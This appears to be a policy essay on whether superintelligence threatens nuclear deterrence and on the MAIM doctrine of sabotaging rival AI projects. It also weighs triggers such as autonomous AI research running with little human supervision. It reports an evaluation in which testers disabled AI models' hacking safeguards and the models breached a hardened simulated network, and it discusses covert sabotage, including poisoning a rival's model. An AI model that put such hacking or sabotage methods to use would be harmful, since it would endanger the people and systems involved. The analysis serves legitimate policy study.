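But results like this usually apply to exact answers in the worst case, and an attacker might get by with a good approximation. Decoys make relying on an approximation riskier, because they let the defender push the problem toward the worst case, and a first strike can tolerate very few mistakes. A larger gap in the argument is that an attacker can sometimes avoid the search altogether. A spy, a stolen patrol schedule or a hacked communications network could reveal where a submarine is without any sensor fusion.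 Winter-Levy agrees that the technical problem is very hard, but says he might not go as far as Geist.

Geist also expects AI to make military deception more effective, an argument that does not depend on what computers can solve. AI would then act as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If he is right, a lagging state could protect its weapons with AI much less advanced than its rival's. Some of the best countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads to hide mobile launchers, need no AI.

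### The case that AI could do it

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They mention advanced missile defenses, next-generation drones and destructive cyberweapons, but put more weight on how quickly such a state could develop and field breakthroughs. They do not say how that state would find its rivals' nuclear-armed submarines. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, helps explain why speed could matter. It argues that states have always had time to invest in their second-strike forces because technology advanced slowly, and that superintelligence could put one state years or even centuries ahead.

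Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent systems to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib, who cite his prediction, are unsure whether to believe it, partly because nuclear weapons are old technology without network connections.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a more detailed scenario. He argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost rather than physics. He expects AI to take over most engineering work and, by the mid-2030s, possibly to cut the leading state's hardware costs tenfold. That state could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, laser satellites that scan up to 200 meters below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones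 that follow what the satellites find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the strike. Very accurate low-yield warheads might also keep deaths in the tens of thousands, which could weaken the taboo against using them.

Pimpale's own figures suggest smaller savings. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of those costs, total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require savings of roughly 70% to 80% on production, which includes welding, launch operations and materials. However, Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too, and that military products involve extra paperwork that AI could handle.

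He illustrates the effect with a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the two cost the same. Still, a state that AI had made enormously richer might be willing to pay more than its rival.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about progress that outsiders cannot see, unlike a buildup of tens of thousands of interceptors, which would be hard to hide. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If AI suddenly found China's mobile launchers in that data, China might not know it had become vulnerable. They think the danger depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and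 had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never got good enough for a disarming strike.

On balance, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but they say very fast AI progress could change that. Even then, a state might not use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

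### Can AI hack a nuclear command system?

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and AI has recently improved fast at it. The latest evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and let them work without human help.

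Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Each break-in typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In April, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time.

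A real attack would be harder in some respects. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A nuclear command system also differs from a company network because much of it is air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks, so an attacker would need another way in, such as a bribed technician or a tampered component. The Stuxnet malware did reach an isolated Iranian plant and damage centrifuges there, but it had to work at only one site, and American nuclear command alone consists of more than 150 systems.

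Winter-Levy points out that an attacker also cannot test its malware on the real networks, because a test could look like the start of a war. It would have to rely on a model of systems it knows little about. Keeping hidden access for years also risks discovery. Fearon expects states to isolate their systems more rigorously, and to protect the radio messages they still need by combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even if AI breaks the encryption, a message disguised with these codes stays secret as long as the codes are never reused.

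The AISI result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. It does show that a hardened network can go from safe to routinely breached within months, faster than governments normally replace military communications. Early-warning systems may be the more immediate concern. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack them outright but could confuse them, delay them or make their operators doubt what they see.

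### Advantages short of domination

Even if deterrence holds, a lead in AI could still give a state a large advantage. Nuclear threats are believable only when a state's vital interests are at stake. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody expected the United States to risk its cities over Ukraine. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win proxy wars, and perhaps to start more of them. If China were that state, they think the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world.

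Fearon accepts part of this, for example that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favor defenders overall, since an attacker has to cross open ground. He still leaves room for serious losses for whoever falls behind, and a government might want to race to avoid them. But such losses are a weaker reason for sabotage than the fear of being conquered.

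### When leaders believe in a decisive advantage

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, the AI race could still lead to war. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI really is, or what it would do, than on what leaders believe about it. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a disarming first strike might attack first, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

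Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and believe that their own side had such an advantage. That seems less likely, because acting on the belief would mean relying on an untested system to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Leaders have to be almost certain that a first strike will work before they launch one, but a modest suspicion that a rival could launch one is enough for them to start preparing against it.

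American missile defenses could not stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon notes that Russian worries about them seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon. States that feared AI would threaten their second strike might go further. They could let lower-ranking officers order a launch, fire as soon as sensors report an attack, or build new versions of Dead Hand. These measures would help preserve the second strike but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is improbable and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

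This creates a problem for MAIM's advocates. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as their security experts grasp how alarming superintelligence is. Officials need that warning if superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence, but a false warning gives them a reason to fight over an advantage that neither side can get. Lalwani recommends that governments choose their words carefully when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon.

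## Does the threat of sabotage deter?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a state that knows its rivals will wreck its bid for dominance may decide not to make one. Deterrence scholars at RAND reply that the threat probably would not deter anyone and could start the war it is meant to prevent.

### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors begin with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. They argue that this state has reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds, because its own survival is at risk whether or not the rival would keep control of the system.

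Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They consider it the most likely path to dominance, because a lead of a few months could become enormous once research moved at machine speed. People would also supervise very little of the work, so even allies of the state pursuing it would have grounds to object.

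MAIM also assumes that states can carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can because huge, hot data centers are hard to put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI development.

The means of attack form an escalation ladder. The first rung is espionage, which intelligence agencies already conduct. The second is covert sabotage, which might degrade a training run or, in an example from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), poison a model. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centers and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. According to Abecassis, a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

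The MAIM proposal does not assume that this standoff would be stable without further measures. It calls for states to tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. It also calls for data centers to be located far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for inspections, possibly with AI's help, so that states don't have to rely on spies alone. It recommends that states avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing for a breakout.

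Asking a country to leave its most valuable technology open to attack has a nuclear precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses, which kept each country vulnerable to the other. One defender of MAIM, commenting under the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that a state could keep its rivals' data centers vulnerable by threatening any rival that tried to build a large one underground.

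The precedent has a weakness, though, because missile defenses had one main purpose, whereas computer security also keeps out criminals and terrorists. The same strategy paper calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. In his essay for IAPS, Delaney lists policies that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might support, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into AI projects and attack them without missiles. A company that did this could not ensure that only those rivals got in.

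### A prediction or a recommendation?

MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they do. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME for a wider audience, predicted that MAIM would become the default once nations understood the stakes, much as the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly had given way to MAD.

Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%.

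The figures are personal judgments, but they show how much has to go right. They also leave out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the threat works and nobody has to carry it out. Delaney recognizes this possibility and says that if Washington expected both the attacks and its own retreat, the best American strategy might be not to race, at least visibly.

### Striking first

Mazarr writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." Neither superpower could gain by striking first under MAD, so both could wait. MAIM makes striking first the policy, since sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, and each side announces that it is ready to attack. Mazarr repeats a warning from the March 2025 commentary he co-wrote with Rehman and others that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

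A short calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose a state suspects that its rival is about to win the AI race. Let u be the chance that the suspicion is right, s the chance that sabotage would work, L the loss if the rival wins, and R the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when

u × s × L > R.

For a nuclear first strike, s was tiny and R was the destruction of one's own country, so no amount of suspicion could justify it. MAIM's threat, by contrast, is believable only if R is low enough that a state would attack, and then weak evidence may be enough to justify attacking. If L is 100, s is 50% and R is 5, an attack becomes worthwhile once u exceeds 10%, and a government that attacked at that threshold would be wrong nine times out of ten.

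If R were 40, the state would attack only when it was more than 80% sure. That would prevent many false alarms, but the rival would know that it could keep racing as long as the evidence stayed ambiguous. Under MAIM, a state therefore can't both make its threat very believable and wait for strong evidence before attacking, unless states can see each other's projects clearly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this will be harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

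*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out the nuclear case from the attacker's side. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore I, a strike with a 1% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 99 times as large as the damage from retaliation. No prize is that large if the damage is the loss of one's own country.

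The paper finds no such brake in the race to AGI. A state that waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, and a state that goes ahead faces no second strike, so the expected harm from a disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. MAIM would in effect add the missing brake by penalizing racing, but only if the penalty is large enough.

### What a racing state has to lose

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter, because a state that halts its program loses essentially the same thing as a state whose program a rival destroys. A state that expects sabotage therefore has little to lose by continuing.

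To make this precise, let V be the gain from winning the race compared with halting, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any extra punishment. A racing state has a 1 − q chance of gaining V and a q chance of losing C. If it cares only about the average result, the threat deters it only when

qC > (1 − q)V.

With no extra punishment, C is zero and the threat never deters, because even if sabotage worked 99% of the time, a 1% chance of winning would still be better than none. If sabotage works 90% of the time, C has to exceed V/9 for the threat to deter. At 50% it has to exceed V, and at 25% it has to exceed 3V.

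This is the nuclear formula with the race in place of the first strike and the cost I equal to zero. MAD deters because the penalty D is the attacker's own destruction. In MAIM's basic threat, the corresponding penalty C is close to zero.

Rehman and colleagues overstate the point a little, because racing costs money that a halting state could spend on something else. With that cost added to the formula as I, the threat deters when qC + I exceeds (1 − q)V. If sabotage is 90% reliable and there is no extra punishment, the wasted investment would have to exceed a tenth of V. That is possible if V is a commercial advantage, but much less likely if V is lasting dominance over every other country, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says is at stake.

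The calculation so far also assumes that a state is safe if it halts. Suppose instead that after halting or being sabotaged, the state has a probability r of seeing a rival win, in which case it loses L. Winning the race would also avert this risk, so V in the formula becomes V + rL. If V and L are both 100 and sabotage is 90% reliable, raising r from zero to 50% increases the necessary punishment from about 11 to about 17. Inspections that showed each side that the other had stopped would lower r, which may strengthen deterrence as much as a better cyberweapon would.

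### Can punishment fill the gap?

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without algebra. One of his seven conditions for deterrence is that the harm a state threatens must outweigh what its opponent stands to gain. He argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than guarantee its failure, and that delay is a weak threat against a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. The deterring state would therefore have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would replace deterrence by denial, which strategists often consider more stable, with a more dangerous contest of punishments.

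Heavier punishment may also be self-defeating, because q depends on both whether the rival dares to attack and whether the attack works. To take invented numbers, suppose a state is 90% likely to launch a cyberattack that has a 50% chance of success. Then q is 45%, and C has to exceed 1.2 times V. If the state is only 30% likely to launch a missile strike that has a 90% chance of success, q is 27%, and C has to exceed 2.7 times V. A more destructive threat can therefore need a far larger punishment to deter, because it is less credible.

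Wildeford and Delaney argue that a threat of sabotage may not be believed because the target can deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They describe a strategy in which Washington promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centers and conceals its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed triggers and escalation ladders. MAIM's defender in the comments considers the strategy a plausible way to subvert the regime. An escalation ladder would partly address the problem, because a state that has already carried out small attacks is easier to believe when it threatens a larger one.

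Delaney's estimates show how much MAIM depends on punishment. His first two figures combine to give a 42% chance that China would both fear the outcome and delay American AI by six months. Even if such a delay counted as stopping the project, C would have to exceed about 1.4 times V. He still thinks the United States would more likely than not back down if the attacks came, mainly because the public would dread a major war and has little interest in dominating the world. In the model's terms, he expects C to be large and V small. If he is right, deterrence would come mostly from fear of war.

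However, a state can gain on average from racing and still lose most of the time. If V is 100, C is 5 and sabotage is 90% reliable, the average gain is 5.5, but the state loses nine times out of ten. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might turn down that gamble, particularly if losing meant wasting an enormous investment. But he also thinks fear or ambition could lead them to accept it, and that a government might leave private companies alone to protect its chance of winning.

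An online critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and says that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This claim is too strong, because if both states have halted, neither gains by starting to race as long as qC exceeds (1 − q)V and each would carry out its threat. It does hold for sabotage without extra punishment, provided that states care only about their average payoff and racing costs them nothing.

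### "MAIM is not retaliation"

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM relies on preemption and MAD on retaliation. They describe the comparison between the two as a teaching device, and say MAD has worked even though its assumptions often fit reality imperfectly.

This is a good answer to part of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison. They list seven features that made MAD work, including certainty about who attacked and retaliatory forces that survive a first strike. A saboteur doesn't need such forces, because losing a data center would not normally stop a country from hacking someone else's. But other features matter just as much for preemption: a clear trigger, the ability to see when a rival has reached it, confidence that the attack will work, and a shared understanding of the threat. The defender in the comments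 concedes that real differences make MAD much more stable than MAIM.

Deterrence also depends on shared understanding, because a threat cannot deter a government that has never heard it or does not take it seriously. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive AI advantage. MAIM's proponents could reply that governments will learn, as they learned to live with MAD, but until they do, the prediction that MAIM is the default remains unconfirmed.

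The appeal to preemption also weakens their own argument. If MAIM works only by stopping projects, C is zero, and the model then gives no deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but in that case force was used after deterrence had failed. Years of sanctions, sabotage and threats did not persuade Iran to give up uranium enrichment, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

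Preemption could still keep superintelligence from being built if every attack worked. But it would require carrying out the attacks, and the appeal of deterrence is that the threat makes them unnecessary.

### Anonymous sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages racing regardless of who is responsible. They are right as far as q is concerned, since sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not the owner can identify the culprit. Anonymity even makes the threat more credible, because a state that expects to escape blame has less retaliation to fear.

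Punishment differs from denial because a government that cannot tell who is attacking it, or why, does not know what it must do to make the attacks stop. It might mistake sabotage for an ordinary software fault, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Anonymity also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, elsewhere in the reply, that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has gone too far. A rival can learn that only if it recognizes the attack and connects it to its own behavior. Attribution therefore matters for the escalation ladder even though covert denial can work without it, and the model suggests that denial alone is not enough.

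### Slowing or redirecting the race

The best answer MAIM's proponents give to Rehman and colleagues is that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race. States could direct the threat of sabotage at especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push a rival toward safer ones.

The model supports them here, because the racing state now has an alternative to halting. Suppose a recursion is worth 100 to it, but sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time, so the average gain is 10. A slower route under human supervision is worth 40, but rivals tolerate it and sabotage stops it only 10% of the time, so the average gain is 36. The state will choose the slower route even without extra punishment, and would do so as long as that route was worth more than about 11. The objection that a state loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged does not apply, because the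 state never has to halt.

The threat of sabotage can push a state toward a slower, safer method only if its rival leaves that method alone. If a state expects sabotage whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to choose the safer method. Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step is also a promise not to shoot if that person stops. States may find that promise hard to keep. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but nothing halted AI development in the games he had seen.

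Slowing everyone down may be worthwhile in itself. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer MAIM to racing partly because it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. But they warn that AI-driven progress in surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. In that case q would fall just as the projects became more dangerous.

Delay can also be a stronger threat than Abecassis allows. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. Sabotage that delayed only the United States by six months would have erased that lead and most of the reason to fear American dominance. If each side delayed the other by six months, the gap would stay the same.

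Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. But protection also lowers q, the chance that sabotage succeeds. If q fell from 90% to 50%, a racing state's average gain from a prize of 100 would rise from 10 to 50, so it would be willing to spend up to 40 on protection. The threat could thus produce the hidden, fortified project that MAIM is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening would confirm the rival's hostile intentions and justify further steps against it. That may be true, but those steps would move both sides closer to war.

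### Does the danger come from racing itself?

Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead a frightened state to attack whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", arguing that sabotage is self-defense against an aggressive bid for dominance.

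Calling an attack self-defense changes the calculation only if other governments agree, in which case the attacker could expect less retaliation. The likelihood of an attack without MAIM matters more. If states would probably attack anyway, agreed triggers and a ladder of limited steps could make the outcome less violent, but if they would not, a doctrine of sabotage would introduce a danger that had barely existed.

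Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they think leaders might risk war if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

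Hendrycks and Khoja's defense is therefore weakest now and strongest late in a race, when everyone can see that the race is nearly over. Before then, MAIM would require governments to prepare for attacks that few are currently considering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still judges a regime of threatened sabotage likely to be safer than an international arms race, if each side can see and disrupt the other's work. Even under such a regime, states might build dangerous AI.

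The first part of that condition is a problem for using threats to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would give states the leverage to demand transparency, which rivals would otherwise have little reason to offer. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a project it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see the project. He suggests states could avoid this problem by threatening something already visible, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unconnected with AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist it as blackmail.

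## Would a state know when to act?

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger that both sides can recognize. MAIM's main candidate is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed.

To be sure that a recursion had begun, a foreign government would have to establish that its rival had an AI that could do research unaided, was running it on a large scale, was using its results to build the next model and was leaving the important decisions to it. Only the scale leaves much physical evidence, because running thousands of copies of an AI takes a lot of chips and electricity.

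### What satellites, power use and spies reveal

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, which is true of large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

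That limit matters if the rival builds a secret facility, but a recursion could just as well begin in a data center everyone knows about. The roof looks the same whether a company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

Monitoring power use has similar limits. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, and a load that large shows up in a utility's records. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. A state could also generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for a cluster this size. Chips are also improving, with work per watt growing about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, work that takes 130 megawatts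 today would take about 12 in five years, close to the limit for satellite detection.

Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that finer measurements of power use may show whether a data center is developing models or running finished ones for users. Such measurements would help less in detecting a recursion, because the AI researchers are finished models too. Their power use while designing a new AI may look much like that of models writing software for paying customers.

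A country's chip purchases show how large a recursion it could run, but not whether it is running one. The data on purchases is also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

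Spies are the best source on who is directing the research. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In the August 2025 essay on observability for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to penetrate than American ones, and warns that either government might plant false information. He also points out that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can steal its secrets. The target cannot tell whether the spy is there to monitor or to steal, so the espionage that MAIM relies on may raise tensions.

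### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Arnold mainly objects that MAIM's proponents rely too much on chips, computing power and data centers as measures of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much and are harder for outsiders to see. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

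DeepSeek is only a partial precedent, because R1 brought a Chinese company closer to the American leaders rather than far ahead of them. A recursion would probably also need much more computing power. But DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, and a government that failed to anticipate it might do worse with a model that its maker wanted to hide.

Intelligence agencies have also seriously underestimated and overestimated nuclear programs. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came at least five years before intelligence agencies had expected it. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programs, but the United States found no such programs after invading the next year. The Iraqi case is the more worrying precedent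 for MAIM because a government acted on a false alarm.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Suppose also that its intelligence service detects 90% of real recursions but raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such situations, the service would detect 45 of the 50 real recursions and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 cases. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, would be correct.

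Whether that justifies an attack depends on how much the state expects to lose by attacking. In the earlier example, where the loss if the rival won was 100, a state that expected to lose 5 by attacking would strike once it was 10% sure, so a single alarm would be more than enough. About two in three attacks made on a single alarm would hit a rival that had not begun a recursion. If the state expected to lose 40, it would wait until it was 80% sure. A second alarm would raise its confidence to 81%, but only if it came from an independent source, since two agencies that rely on the same informant have little more evidence than one.

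Detecting more of the real recursions would hardly help. Even if the service detected every one, an alarm would be correct only 34% of the time. For a single alarm to be correct 80% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2%. The most valuable intelligence is therefore whatever rules out innocent explanations. Satellites are bad at providing it, but a rival could provide it by admitting inspectors.

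The risk of a false alarm also grows with each assessment. A government that repeated the assessment every three months for three years would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In practice they would not be, because analysts would learn from some mistakes and repeat others.

The initial 5% is the least reliable number here because nobody has ever observed a recursion. A government that started at 30% would be 79% sure after one alarm. Two governments could therefore receive the same intelligence and reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about what AI will do, and better spying would not settle that disagreement.

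Arnold expects frightened governments to lean toward attacking, because missing a real recursion could leave them permanently dominated. Each side would know the other was thinking this way. A state that believed it was about to be attacked on suspicion would have a reason to attack first, even if it had no recursion under way.

### Too gradual or too fast

A trigger also has to mark a real change in the rival's behavior. Mazarr doubts there will be such a change, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps." He also expects AI to advance much faster in some fields than in others, and many advances to take years to become usable products or weapons. If he is right, no single moment would justify a war.

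One of Abecassis's conditions for deterrence, in his essay for MIRI, is that a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the trigger. A trigger defined as *fully* autonomous research does not meet this condition, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose research consists of tasks that follow one another, and AI does its share in almost no time. The overall speed then depends only on the share left to people:

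speedup = 1 / (share of the work that people still do).

By Amdahl's law, research goes twice as fast if people still do half the work, ten times as fast if they do a tenth, and 100 times as fast if they do a hundredth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. A company could get that speedup while people still did a tenth of the work, and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

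Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing" in conflicts such as Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor moves in steps that are each too small to justify a response. He expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, so a rival would struggle to say which increase was intolerable.

He also has the opposite worry, that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it.

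The time a state has to act depends on how much faster research becomes and how far away superintelligence was when the recursion began. If it was ten years away at the old pace, a tenfold speedup leaves a year; if it was two years away, about ten weeks. Suppose evidence takes a month to reach a government's leaders, they take another month to confirm it and decide, and the sabotage takes a third. They would have time to spare in the first case but would be too late in the second. Agencies that already had access to the rival's networks could move faster, but they would have to gain that access before they knew whether they needed it.

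Mazarr and Abecassis may both be right, if years of small steps lead to a short final phase. Anyone who expects rapid recursion can dismiss Mazarr's gradualism, but then has to take Abecassis's worry about speed more seriously. Choosing a trigger is therefore difficult under either forecast.

Abecassis would set the trigger much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor those more easily and would have longer to respond. But an early trigger would also apply to harmless projects and delay many benefits of AI, and Abecassis accepts that his alternative amounts to forestalling advanced AI altogether. That is close to what MIRI's treaty proposes, but far from what MAIM's proponents want.

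### Is the trigger clearer in 2026?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but finds that much less is understood about how far automation will speed up AI progress. That speedup would make a recursion dangerous, so a government could watch its rival approach full automation and still not know whether an attack was warranted.

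Public products have also become a poorer guide to what a company can do. Miles Brundage noted in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but that by 2025 outside testing before a release typically lasted days or weeks. Rivals could then learn a good deal by using the public version. The leading companies now have stronger models that they have not released. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer that uses its AI only internally, such as for AI research, can delay the wider effects that would otherwise alert outsiders.

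These changes have opposite effects on the earlier calculation. As automation advances, a recursion becomes more likely, which makes any given alarm more believable. To use invented figures, if the initial probability rose from 5% to 20%, an alarm would be right 69% of the time. But ordinary research would also look more like a recursion, so the beginning of one would be harder to identify. If the rate of false alarms also rose from 10% to 30% as a result, an alarm would be right only 43% of the time.

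Governments do not seem to have settled what they would look for. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* warned that the emergence of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable." It recommended that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track progress, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The United States would have less need of either if it had already decided what would prompt it to act.

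### Can an unclear trigger deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. The United States has warned that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response but has not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. They add that laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. They agree that a trigger can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

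Delaney gives a similar example from Europe in his essay for IAPS. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew it could enter NATO airspace unpunished.

These examples show that not every deterrent threat needs an exact trigger. They fit a recursion less well, because they involve uncertainty about the response to an act that both sides can see. If hackers blacked out half of the United States, everyone would notice, and the attackers would know they had done it. With a recursion, the two sides could disagree about whether anything had happened at all. It is also hard to know how much nuclear threats have protected the grid, since a rival may have had no reason to cause a blackout in peacetime.

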